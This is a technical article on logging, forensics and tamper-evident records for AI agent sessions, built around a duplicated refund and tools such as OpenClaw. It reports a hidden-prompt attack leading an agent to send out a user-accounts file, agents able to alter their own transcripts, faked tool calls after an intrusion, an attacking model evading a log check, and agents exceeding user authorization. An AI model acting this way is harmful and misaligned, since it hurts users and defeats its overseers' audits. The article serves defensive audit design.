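The customer might come back the next day and ask where the money for order B is. That would start a new session with a new trace identifier, and perhaps a different model. If the agent can find only a record that the first attempt timed out, it may pay a third time. The system therefore has to store the refund's status under the order number, outside any session, so the next agent can find it.

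Software development regularly has this problem because a single change often takes several sessions. Kainan and Hershman designed *Agentic process evidence* for this case. It defines a process as the work toward one business goal, with one outcome and any number of sessions. The outcome can be a code change (a commit in the version-control system Git), a review verdict or a resolved support case. A process is very similar to a transaction, but it can be much larger than a single refund.

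In their main example, a developer and a coding agent limit how often clients may call a shop's order service. The work takes three sessions and just under 20 minutes, and ends in one commit. Eighteen seconds later, software attached to the harness signs a statement that binds the pieces together:

| What the statement links | How | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The sessions to each other | A process identifier | A name based on the task |
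| The sessions to the result | The commit's address and hash | Commit bf02510 |
| The result to its history | The address and hash of each session log | Three logs |
| The work to its purpose | The ticket that asked for it | FIN-3678 |
| The work to people | An owner and, optionally, reviewers | The same developer for both |

From the commit, a reviewer can find the statement, retrieve each session log it cites and check each log against its hash. A company that learns a tool was compromised can search in the other direction, starting with the session logs where the tool appears, then finding the statements that cite those logs, and finally the commits.

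The process identifier is needed because the result often has no name when work begins. Git creates a commit's identifier only when someone commits. The example is slightly inconsistent here, since its process identifier contains the first digits of the commit's hash, which nobody could have known during the first session. The log of that session also includes the commit, although the session ended about 18 minutes before the commit existed. In a real system, the software would have to add the commit to the log afterwards, before computing the log's hash. Git users also rewrite their local history, which changes the identifiers, so Kainan and Hershman recommend tying the statement to the commit that reaches the company's main branch.

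Some links are missing from the design. The statement links sessions to a commit but not to individual lines of code, and Kainan and Hershman list line-level links as future work. Neither the session log nor the statement has a standard field for the credential used for each tool call. The statement also covers only the sessions that the recording software captured. If the developer had pasted in a function from a chat in a web browser, the statement would still list three sessions, and its signature would still be valid.

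The format also covers customer support, with a ticket number in place of a commit. In the example, an agent applies a 14-day refund policy to an order and denies the refund within 17 seconds. The support version assumes that one session handles the whole case. Order B had a follow-up chat the next day, so the shop would need to list both session logs under one ticket, as the format already allows for code.

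Kainan and Hershman describe the components of this system but do not report on its use. There are no figures yet on how often a session goes unrecorded or the software assigns one to the wrong commit. A company that wanted to try the design could measure both on a few hundred commits whose history its developers still remember.

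## Recording a whole session

The customer's message and the agent's closing reply are part of the session but not of any transaction, and longer sessions contain far more of this shared material. Suppose the customer had written earlier, while asking about delivery times, "I'm boarding soon, so if anything fails, just do it again." That sentence could explain event 6 better than any record of refund B, but someone who read only the transaction for order B would never see it.

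The session also preserves the order of events across transactions. If the agent looked up the shop's refund policy only after it had paid A and B, each refund looks fine by itself, and the late lookup is visible only in the full sequence.

Other changes are too gradual to appear in any one event. An agent might refuse a late return, offer to look into it ten messages later, then offer a voucher, and finally give a full refund. Each reply is a plausible answer to the message before it. An auditor has to compare the beginning of the session with the end to notice that the agent abandoned the return policy.

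### The session files of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, examined what it leaves on disk. They installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual Linux machine, carried out one action at a time, such as sending a message or adding a calendar event, and saved a copy of the disk after each one. Comparing consecutive copies showed which files each action had changed, and they could check the recovered content against what they had typed.

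An examiner would start with the index file, `sessions.json`. It matches each conversation's readable key, such as `agent:main:main`, to a session identifier, which is also the file name of the transcript. In the transcript, every line is a complete record. The first line gives the session's identifier, creation time and working directory. Each later line has its own `id` and a `parentId` that points to the entry it follows. If the refund chat had run on OpenClaw, the part about order B would look roughly like this:

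| `id` | `parentId` | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4 | e3 | Model response | Reasoning, then call c2: refund order B, 45 euros |
| e5 | e4 | Tool result for c2 | Timeout |
| e6 | e5 | Model response | Reasoning, then call c3: refund order B, 45 euros |
| e7 | e6 | Tool result for c3 | Confirmed |

The parent identifiers give the order of the entries without relying on a clock. The recorded reasoning is what the model's provider chose to return, which for some models is only a summary.

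Other files fill in what the transcript leaves out:

| Artefact | What an examiner can recover | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| `sessions.json` | The list of sessions, their transcripts, models and channels | Omits deleted sessions |
| Transcript (`.jsonl`) | Messages, returned reasoning, tool calls and results, changes of model | Lacks the exact input to the model |
| Daily logs | Start and end of each run and tool call, sometimes the tools on offer | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours |
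| `openclaw.json` and its backups | Current and earlier settings | Gives only approximate dates for each version |
| Memory files | Notes the agent kept for later | Show the latest version |
| `cron/runs/` | Scheduled tasks that ran without a fresh request | Covers scheduled work only |

When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but keeps the transcript in the same folder, adding `.deleted` and the time to its name. An examiner who relies on the index would miss this file. If a tool call appears in a daily log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. Examiners have to check this quickly, preferably on a copy of the disk, because OpenClaw deletes old logs as it starts up.

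The user may not have seen every line in the transcript. With Google's Gemini models, OpenClaw sends the user only the text marked as final, not the reasoning or tool details. The customer in the refund case may therefore never have learned of the timeout.

Gruber and Hilgert also found that the same request can leave different traces. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file that lists tasks for the agent to check periodically. So if there is no scheduled job, someone may still have asked for a reminder. The study covered one operating system and did not examine main memory or network traffic, which might have held more traces.

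The file locations are already out of date. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, the program now keeps sessions and transcripts in one SQLite database per agent and uses `sessions.json` only to migrate old data. The entries still have an `id` and a `parentId`. An examiner therefore has to find out which version of OpenClaw was running to know where to look for them.

### Where a session ends

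A session can end because the user or the program closes it, because nothing has happened for a while, or because the process stops. Amplitude, an analytics software company, recommends in its *Agent Analytics FAQ and troubleshooting* that a session be closed explicitly when the job is done. Otherwise its software closes the session after 30 minutes without an event. By default, it also closes any session after 24 hours, even an active one. Operators can change the idle limit, for example to 240 minutes for a support ticket that someone works on over several hours.

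Amplitude warns developers against adding their own short session timer. If the limit is two minutes, a user who pauses longer than that to read an answer comes back to a new session. The automatic scoring then runs on parts of conversations and underestimates how often the agent completes its task, and the customer pays for several sessions instead of one.

Even a 30-minute timeout can be too short. If the customer checks a bank account after 40 minutes and writes that the money for order B has arrived twice, Amplitude will already have closed the session and scored it without the complaint. The timer also counts from the last event received, so an agent that waits 35 minutes for one slow tool looks the same as one whose user has left.

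A session can also include too much. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, all direct messages to an agent go into one shared session by default. This is practical for a single user, but if several people write to the agent, their private messages share the same context. An investigator then needs a sender on every message to tell different people's instructions apart in the transcript. The Telegram messages in the forensic study included the sender's name and account number.

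Products also differ in what they count as activity. OpenClaw has an optional idle limit that only contact with a user can extend, whereas any event from the agent restarts Amplitude's 30-minute timer. If a scheduled task ran every 20 minutes overnight, OpenClaw's limit could expire while Amplitude's timer kept restarting. OpenClaw then opens a new session only when the next message arrives, which may be hours after the old one became idle.

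The rules for starting a new session can change between versions of one product. OpenClaw used to start a new session each day after 4 a.m. by default, and the command `/reset` created a new session identifier, according to *Session management deep dive* in an earlier edition of its documentation. OpenClaw now has no automatic reset, and its *Session keys, ids, and transcript events* describes `/reset` as a boundary within a session, so the session keeps its identifier. A company that counts sessions per week could see the number drop after an update even if people used the agent just as much.

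When OpenClaw shuts down normally, it saves a marker for every running session. After the restart, it asks the agent to check files, processes and outside actions before continuing. A crash leaves no marker, so OpenClaw looks for saved runs that never finished. Neither method shows whether an outside action took place, and OpenClaw warns that a restart does not prove that an action happened exactly once.

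If a transcript breaks off after a tool call, the run may have crashed or still be in progress, or someone may have cut the file short. A closing record with the time, the reason the session ended and the number of the last event would distinguish these cases. After a crash, the harness has to write this record the next time it starts and label it as reconstructed.

Some sessions are designed to leave no transcript. OpenClaw's incognito sessions exist only in memory and disappear after 24 hours or at the next restart, whichever comes first. They may still leave traces, because the agent's tools can write files. If the agent runs on Codex, Codex also copies each user message to a diagnostic database on disk, and OpenClaw can't turn this off.

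### When the model read something other than the transcript

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. As a session approaches this limit, the harness shortens the input. The transcript usually keeps the original text, so it can contain passages that the model could no longer see.

One method is to trim old tool results. OpenClaw's *Session pruning* describes an option that cuts results longer than 4,000 characters to their first and last 1,500. If the context stays about half full and enough tool output remains, OpenClaw replaces whole results with the placeholder "[Old tool result content cleared]". Suppose the agent had read the payment provider's 10,000-character terms early in the chat, and a sentence in the middle warned that a timeout does not mean a payment has failed. After trimming, the model would no longer see that warning. An investigator reading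 the full transcript could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it.

OpenClaw saves these replacements in the transcript, so an examiner can work out what the model received. This is harder when the model's provider does the trimming. When OpenClaw connects directly to Anthropic with an API key, it leaves the trimming to Anthropic's servers. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, the servers start clearing at 60,000 tokens and keep the three most recent tool uses. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that the customer's software keeps the full, unmodified history, so the record also needs the provider's report of what it removed and when.

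Compaction goes further and replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. OpenClaw does this after a turn if

$$\text{tokens in context} > \text{context window} - \text{reserve}$$

With a window of 200,000 tokens and the default minimum reserve of 20,000, compaction starts above 180,000. If OpenClaw then keeps the latest 20,000 tokens, as in its documented settings, the summary replaces about 160,000. OpenClaw adds a `compaction` entry to the transcript with the summary, the previous context size and the identifier of the first entry it kept. If the summary reads "refunds for A, B and C complete", the timeout is no longer in the model's context, and the model has no reason to doubt refund B. The record must also include any summary that Claude writes on Anthropic's servers, as in the version of compaction described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

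A harness can also add text. If a tool call has no result, perhaps because the program crashed, the harness may give the model an artificial one. OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene* describes a result with the warning that the outcome is unknown and that the model should check before repeating anything with side effects. That would have been good advice about order B. But OpenClaw adds this result in memory, so a reader of the stored transcript might not learn that the model had received the advice before it paid again.

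The complete input of every model call would settle these questions, and Gruber and Hilgert list its absence as one of the main limits on reconstructing what an agent did. Storing it in full is expensive because each input repeats most of the one before. In a session with 100 model calls that each add 1,000 tokens, the transcript has 100,000 tokens, but the separate inputs add up to

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 5{,}050{,}000$$

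tokens, about 50 times as much. A cheaper record lists the entries that went into each call, any replacement text, and the versions of the standing instructions and tool descriptions, together with a hash of the finished input. An investigator can then rebuild the input and check it against the hash. OpenClaw already saves its trimmed results in a similar way, storing only the changes and a complete list after at most 31 of them.

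### Memory from earlier sessions

Suppose the agent had written a note on Monday, "payment tool often times out, just retry", and repeated the refund for order B on Wednesday. The cause would be in Monday's session and might not appear in Wednesday's transcript.

In the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, OpenClaw kept daily notes and a file of lasting facts, `MEMORY.md`. The harness inserted `MEMORY.md` into the model's standing instructions, which also told the agent to read the two most recent daily notes. The session index sometimes listed the inserted files and their lengths, but not their content. An examiner who opens these files sees only their current version, but can partly recover earlier versions from the transcripts, which contain the agent's own reads and edits of the files. The transcripts would not show changes the user made in a text editor.

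An agent can also write a note without the user noticing. Before compaction, OpenClaw can run a silent turn in which the agent saves important information to disk. An optional setting lets the agent search its other private conversations, so an idea may come from an old transcript rather than a memory file.

The record should link each note to the session and event that produced it, and link each session to a stored copy of every note the model received, in the version it received. The harness or application is well placed to collect this information. With Anthropic's memory tool, for example, the model requests each change to a memory file and the customer's application carries it out. If a note turned out to come from a malicious web page, the operator could use these links to find every session in which the model received it.

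### Resumed and branched sessions

Because each entry points to its parent, a transcript can branch. Suppose a harness lets a member of staff return to the moment after the timeout and have the agent try again:

```
e5  timeout for order B
├── e6  second refund call for order B       abandoned branch
│   └── e7  confirmed
└── e8  status request for order B           active branch
    └── e9  two payments of 45 euros found
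```

Going back to an earlier point in the conversation does not reverse a payment. The active branch contains one refund call, but there were two payments, so an investigator who read only that branch might blame the provider. An investigator who read the lines in file order might instead conclude, wrongly, that the model knew about e6 and e7 when it chose e8. The record needs to show which branch was active at each moment.

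A branch can also become a new session. OpenClaw can start one from an existing conversation and store the parent session's identifier in the first entry. If the harness copies the earlier entries, a search across both transcripts may find eight refund calls when only four took place, so copied entries should be marked. The parent's identifier is not enough to determine how much history the new session inherited. When OpenClaw branches automatically for a sub-agent or a new thread and the history exceeds about 100,000 tokens, the new session starts without that history. The record should therefore include the entry where the branch began and the part of the history that the new session inherited.

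A session's setup may change between an interruption and the time it resumes. After a restart, for example, OpenClaw uses the owner's current permissions, not the ones saved before the interruption. The first entry after a break should therefore list the model, harness version, available tools and permissions again. Otherwise an auditor could judge later actions by outdated permissions.

### Sub-agents with sessions of their own

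An agent can hand part of a task to a sub-agent. In the recorded turn OpenAI documents, the two sub-agents produced 45% of the model responses, made 40% of the tool calls and used 49% of the tokens. The main agent made six tool calls, five of which only started sub-agents or waited for them. Without the sub-agents' records, an investigator would have missed the command one sub-agent ran and the documents the other fetched.

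Amplitude counts sub-agents as part of the same session if they share its identifier, and gives each agent its own identifier. OpenClaw creates a separate session for each sub-agent, so the link between the sessions matters more. Gruber and Hilgert found this link in several places. The main agent's transcript contains the call that started the sub-agent, with the task and the new session's identifier, and the index may list the parent in a `spawnedBy` field. A separate list of sub-agent runs can also help, but by default OpenClaw removes its entries within 60 minutes of creating them. Even if the index entry is gone, the sub-agent's transcript often remains on disk.

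A sub-agent's transcript can mislead a reader who finds it without the link to its parent session, because the main agent's task appears under the role "user", as if a person had typed it. In a dispute over who ordered a payment, someone who never asked for it could be blamed. The first entry of a sub-agent's session should name the parent session and the exact call that started the sub-agent, mark the instruction as coming from an agent, and list the permissions that the main agent passed on.

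### Messages that belong to no single session

Agents in separate sessions can also write to each other. When one OpenClaw session sends a message to another, the receiving session's transcript again stores it under the role "user", but OpenClaw now labels it as coming from another session and names that session when it can. An examiner can then open both transcripts and compare the message sent with the one received.

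This works as long as the message passes through the harness. Two agents can also communicate through a shared file, a support ticket or a message board, as agents did during the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One session then contains a tool call that writes text and the other contains a tool call that reads it, but neither session necessarily contains a reference to the other agent. In their survey, Wang and colleagues count a logging method as recording communication only if it captures the exchange itself, such as a message between agents or the handover of a task, so local tool calls do not qualify.

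The message itself still needs a record, kept by the file server, ticket system or board that carried it. The record should include an identifier, the content or its hash, the writer's session, and the session and time of every read. The list of reads matters because a message may have many readers or none. If an agent posts "timeouts on the payment tool are harmless, retry at once" and 30 others later issue double refunds, the operator can use the list to separate the agents that had opened the post from those that made the same mistake independently. For the agents that had opened it, the list shows that the text reached them before they acted, but not that it caused the mistake.

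## Where records are captured and how they are protected from alteration

On the first attempt to refund order B, the harness logged a timeout, while the payment provider recorded a payment of 45 euros in its ledger. Both records are accurate. Where a program runs determines which part of an action it can record and who can later change that record.

### Four places to write a record

| Place | What it captures | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
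|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's input and output, tool calls, the results that came back | What a command does once it runs, effects behind a lost answer | The operator, and often the agent itself |
| Gateway between agent and tools | Requests and answers that pass through it, including blocked requests | Calls by another route, work on the agent's own machine, the reason for a call | Whoever runs the gateway |
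| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The reason for an action, effects on other companies' machines | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| System acted on | The effect, such as a payment | The conversation behind the request, requests that never arrived | The company that runs the system |

The harness has access to the most information, because it assembles the model's input and receives the reply, but it records only what its developers programmed it to record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026), a study of whether outsiders can check agent records, found a gap in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies went missing for this reason,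 or because of an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5, and nothing in the saved files indicated that they were missing. Of the study's 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

A gateway is a separate program that the harness must send its tool calls through. If the shop had put one in front of its payment server, the gateway's log might have settled the question of order B. The gateway would have recorded the confirmation if the answer got lost on the way from the gateway to the harness, or a timeout, as the harness did, if it got lost earlier. An agent can easily bypass a gateway if it has another route to the internet. Kainan and Hershman warn that each capture method records only the calls that reach it, so a missing session is no evidence that the agent followed the rules. In one set of tests, Dai and colleagues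 closed the other routes by giving each run a network whose only exit was their logging program. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

The operating system can record what happens inside a command. A harness treats "run the build script" as one tool call, even if the script starts 50 other programs. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that uses eBPF, which runs small observation programs inside the core of the operating system. They asked a coding agent to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read the machine's file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, using a command disguised as a build step. The monitor captured the whole sequence in 521 events and reduced them to 37, which a second model flagged as inconsistent with the task. One staged attack does not show how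 often the method would work. The monitoring slowed three development tasks by 2.9% on average.

In operating-system events alone, a program writing a file looks the same whether the user or an attacker asked for the file. Zheng and colleagues therefore also capture the decrypted traffic between agent and model. They link it to system events by which program started which, by matching text such as file names, and by timing, within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response. A match on timing alone could be a coincidence. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a similar monitor, avoids this problem by linking only programs and files, and it does not infer intent.

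These records can also have gaps. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) reports that broad monitoring of system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, produces large logs and loses a considerable number of events. Zheng and colleagues reduce the volume by keeping only events from the agent and the programs it starts. For order B, even a complete operating-system log on the agent's machine would show two connections to the payment server but no payments.

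The provider received two valid requests with the shop's payment key. Its ledger shows the payments, but not whether an agent, an employee or a thief with the key sent the requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the party choosing an action, the user who asked for it, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be different.

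### What existing logging methods capture

Of the 90 studies in their survey, Wang and colleagues compare 16 on logging in detail and ask whether each one meets ten criteria:

| Question | Criterion | What a method must do to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Where? | Execution | Connect several events to the same run |
| | Invocation | Record individual calls to models or tools |
| | Communication | Record messages or handovers between agents or components |
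| What? | Execution context | Keep the changing state of an agent or workflow, tied to its identity |
| | Inputs and results | Keep the content, not only a status or a time |
| | Runtime metadata | Keep measurements such as duration, token counts or cost |
| | Reasoning | Keep plans or reasons that the agent put into words |
| | Permission information | Keep what the agent was allowed to do |
| How? | Integrated instrumentation | Log from inside the agent's software |
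| | Boundary interception | Capture traffic or actions at a tool, gateway, protocol or system boundary |

Most of the methods Wang and colleagues discuss log from inside the agent's software, where context is easiest to collect. They name four methods that capture activity at an outside boundary and only two that combine information from both places. Five preserve reasoning or permission information, and four follow interactions between agents or components. These counts include only the examples cited for each finding, so they are a rough guide to research practice and weak evidence of how companies log their agents.

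A log from inside the harness could meet nine of the ten criteria and still give the wrong impression of order B. Boundary interception would help only if it captured the provider's answer. None of the criteria covers the provider's ledger or who could alter a log afterwards.

### Storage outside the agent's reach

In an ordinary computer system, the operating system's core writes the audit trail, and the programs under observation cannot change it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a comparison of agents with operating systems, points out that an agent's transcript often lacks this separation, because the process under audit writes it to files that its own tools can modify. An agent with permission to edit files could therefore alter the record of its actions by accident, because of a hidden instruction, or to make its work look successful.

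Access controls inside the harness may not protect a transcript from alteration. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found that in OpenClaw and three similar agents, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages. An attacker who takes over the message-processing code could probably get past the file controls too. A transcript kept where the agent could change it is still useful, but it needs to be checked against a record the agent could not have changed. Kainan and Hershman cite a review that found faked tool calls in transcripts from the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

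The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions. It has to run under an account the agent cannot use, and the harness has to send each event there as it happens. If the harness waits until the session ends, the agent has the whole session to change the local copy. Dai and colleagues used a small separate program that copied the harness's record while the harness was writing it, so any later edit would show up as a difference between the two copies.

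If the access controls worked, such storage proves that the agent did not change an entry after it arrived, but not that the entry was true when the harness sent it. The shop's own administrator may also be able to replace the whole store. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for securing agent records, points out that anyone relying on an append-only log run by the operator still has to trust the operator.

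### A hash chain with three records

A hash chain makes changes visible by including the previous record's hash in the calculation of the next one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization service that runs on a separate machine from the agent, computes the hash of record $i$ like this:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, r_i)$$

$H$ is the hash function, $r_i$ is the content of the record, and $\|$ means that the program joins the pieces before hashing them. The first record uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. With invented hashes of four characters (real ones usually have 64), three records about order B could look like this:

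| No. | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call: refund order B, 45 euros | 0000 | a31f |
| 2 | Result: timeout | a31f | 7c08 |
| 3 | Call: refund order B, 45 euros | 7c08 | e59d |

Records 1 and 3 have the same content but different hashes, because their numbers and previous hashes differ.

Suppose an employee wants the second refund to look justified and changes record 2 from "timeout" to "rejected by provider". A checker that recomputes the hash of record 2 gets b264 instead of 7c08. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with b264, record 3 no longer matches, because it still contains 7c08 as the previous hash. The checking software in *aiAuthZ* recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break, identifying it as a missing number, a wrong previous hash or a changed record.

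The employee can also recompute record 3. The chain then ends in 16fa instead of e59d, and every link is valid. Only someone who had noted e59d before the change can tell that the history was altered.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. Without record 3, the log shows one refund call and a timeout but not the repeated call, and the two remaining records still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents, therefore lets the checker compare the log with a final hash and an entry count kept elsewhere. In this example, a final hash of e59d and a count of three would be enough to reveal the missing record.

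Some systems add a secret key to the hash calculation, so that an intruder without the key cannot compute valid replacements. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain of these keyed hashes against five kinds of tampering, including changed, deleted and reordered entries. The checker detected all 500 attempts on logs of ten entries. This follows almost directly from how keyed hashes work, so the test mainly shows that the software had no obvious faults. Each deletion removed an entry from the middle of the log, so the test does not show whether the checker would detect one missing from the end. The chain also gives no protection against someone who has the key.

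A hash chain whose final hash is stored securely proves that the recorded entries and their order have not changed since that hash was saved. It does not reveal events that the harness never wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its design goals. The recorder guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but not that it receives every event.

### What a signature adds

An auditor needs the secret key to check a keyed hash, and anyone with that key could also have forged the record, which weakens the hash as evidence in a dispute. A digital signature solves this problem because the writer signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the private key has stayed private, a valid signature shows who produced the record and that nobody has altered it since.

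If records are only signed separately, someone can delete one without invalidating the signatures on the others. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires a signature on every record and a hash chain linking them all, so that removing or reordering records leaves a detectable break. Someone can detect that records are missing from the end only if they hold a later record or the chain's final hash.

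The value of a signature depends on who holds the key. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the harness software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each result, using a secret key that the model cannot reach. If the support agent told a customer that a refund had gone through but had never called the payment tool, no valid receipt would support the claim. This works against a model that invents tool calls, but not against faulty or malicious harness software, which holds the key. For the first attempt at order B, the receipt would correctly certify a timeout but would not explain the payment.

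In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request creates the record. The service checks the agent's credential, carries out or refuses the action, and writes a receipt. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public log. The owner can find all receipts for a credential by searching the log for that credential's hash.

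The shop could have found both payments in the public log without access to the provider's ledger, because the receipts there would not depend on the connection that lost the provider's first answer. But the design only works with services that take part, and the owner has to trust them to issue a receipt for every action. A signed receipt for 45 euros is strong evidence of what the provider stated, though the provider could still have made a mistake.

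### Copies held by an outside party

The shop can protect its chain against its own administrators by giving the final hash to someone they do not control. A timestamping service adds the time and signs the result. A transparency log, a public list to which its operator can only add entries, lets anyone compare the hash. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, both methods can show that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. The outside party needs only the hash, not the customer's messages or payment details.

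If the shop deposits its final hash once an hour, an administrator could rewrite entries from the last 59 minutes before anyone outside holds a hash that would expose the change. To recover a lost log, the shop would also need a full copy stored elsewhere.

Sometimes another company already has such a copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored records of 708 model calls and compared them with their own, and all of them matched exactly. Since the operator could not change the provider's copies, the match was good evidence that nobody had rewritten the operator's record of those calls. But the provider's copies covered only traffic with the model. For order B, the provider would have the text "timeout" but no record of the money.

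### Checking a protected log against a second record

All these protections apply after a record has been written. Dai and colleagues tested what happens when the harness itself writes a false record. They gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own record. In 14 runs they made it leave out a reply from the model, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger kept outside the harness exposed the falsehood each time.

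They also found no outside confirmation in any of 16 agent frameworks. Thirteen kept no record that an outsider could check, and the other three had just an append-only log written by the framework itself. An AI model made these judgments by reading the source code, and a model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16. People did not check this result, so a few details could be wrong, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

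People and AI models often miss alterations when they have no second record to check against. Dai and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 records and asked three AI models whether someone had altered them. Two of the models detected 49% of the altered copies. The third detected 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the untouched originals. Twenty human volunteers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, detected 37%.

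*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a log controlled by the audited party cannot establish its own completeness. Suppose the shop states that its agent made only three refund calls, one per order, and the log contains three calls. If the agent had made a fourth call and the harness had left it out, the log would be identical, with the same valid signatures and the same final hash at the timestamping service. Any method that reads only these records must reach the same verdict in both cases, so it cannot reliably confirm the shop's statement.

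One authenticated extra payment can disprove the shop's statement, even if other records are missing. To support the statement, the shop needs an independent record that would have shown every refund call.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives an invented example in which a signed and chained agent log contains three emails and passes every check, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its normal route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The gateway's log proves that the fourth email went out, but showing who sent it would take another record, such as one that identifies the sending program.

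An auditor needs to compare the agent's log with the outside record in both directions, because the log may omit items that appear in the outside record or include invented ones. Using this method with rules fixed in advance, Dai and colleagues found 64 of 66 alterations in runs with GPT-5.5. The check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. All the tasks were short coding jobs of at most seven minutes, and long sessions with many outside services could well be harder to check.

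An attacking AI model that knew the rules found one weakness in the original check. It got 35 invented entries through by repeating genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record. The researchers then allowed each genuine sentence to account for only one entry, and the revised check stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

The second record also has to be captured where the same alteration or gap won't affect it. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before showing it to the model, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result as the harness log. The operating system had separately recorded that the test program ended with an error, which exposed all 11 altered results. Similarly, if the shop's harness log and gateway log both show a timeout for order B, the payment may still have succeeded, because both logs could have missed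 the same answer.

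## Real-time controls on events, transactions and sessions

A tamper-evident log can prove that the second refund for order B went out, but it cannot bring back the 45 euros. What a control needs in order to stop such a refund in time depends on the unit it works on:

| Unit | What the control can do | What the record must already contain | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Allow, refuse or hold one call | The proposed call with its arguments, the agent's permissions, the current rules | Comparing the call with the rules, or having a model judge it |
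| Transaction | Approve or halt one piece of work | The purpose of the work, every earlier attempt and its outcome | Looking up earlier attempts, or waiting for a person |
| Session | Limit, pause or end the whole run | Running totals, or the full history | Updating a total, or having a model read the history |

### Allowing or refusing one call

The 50-euro limit is easy to enforce because the harness has both the amount and the rule before it sends anything, and the control needs no history. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists six options besides allowing or blocking an action: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the arguments, defer until a condition is met, and roll back an effect. Deferring would suit event 6 best because the first attempt is still unresolved.

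When a field is missing, an auditor can call a rule undecidable, but a live control must still decide whether to let the action proceed. The five-plane design lets an action proceed only when every relevant check has approved it, so a refund request without an amount would not be sent.

Many calls can't be judged by comparing a number with a limit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a language model that judges a coding agent's riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and removes the tool results because they may contain hostile instructions.

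In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

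For order B, this input would include the customer's request and two identical refund calls, but not the timeout between them. The classifier might block the second call as a duplicate or treat it as a refund for a second returned item.

### How long a check takes

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before the harness runs it, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls. One call in 20 took longer than 14.7 milliseconds, and one in 100 took longer than 23.1. These figures cover the whole check, including a network request to the checking service. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a customer would not notice the delay.

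Other measurements vary widely, mostly because they cover different parts of the work. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer, gives the time for the policy decision alone. *MCP Guardian* (2025) compares calls to a weather service with and without a gateway that counts, scans and logs them. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), which proposes an agent design with an audited execution layer, gives separate times for writing the log to memory and to a database. *Governed MCP* (2026), a gateway inside the operating system's core, combines fixed rules with a language model.

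| Source | What the figure covers | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Five-plane architecture | Policy decision | Under 0.01 |
| *Governed MCP* | Fixed rules and log entry | 0.011 |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Log entry in memory | 0.039 to 0.056 (medians) |
| *AgentWall* | Policy decision | 0.198 (average) |
| *MCP Guardian* | Counting, scanning and logging at a gateway | 3.8 (difference between medians) |
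| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Log entry in a database | 6.34 (median) |
| Nian and colleagues | Complete check with network request | 8.3 (median) |
| *Governed MCP* | Classification by a language model | About 358 |

Applying a fixed rule takes almost no time, less than writing the log safely. The only check in the table that a user might notice is the one by a language model. At 358 milliseconds per call, *Governed MCP* can handle about 2.8 calls per second.

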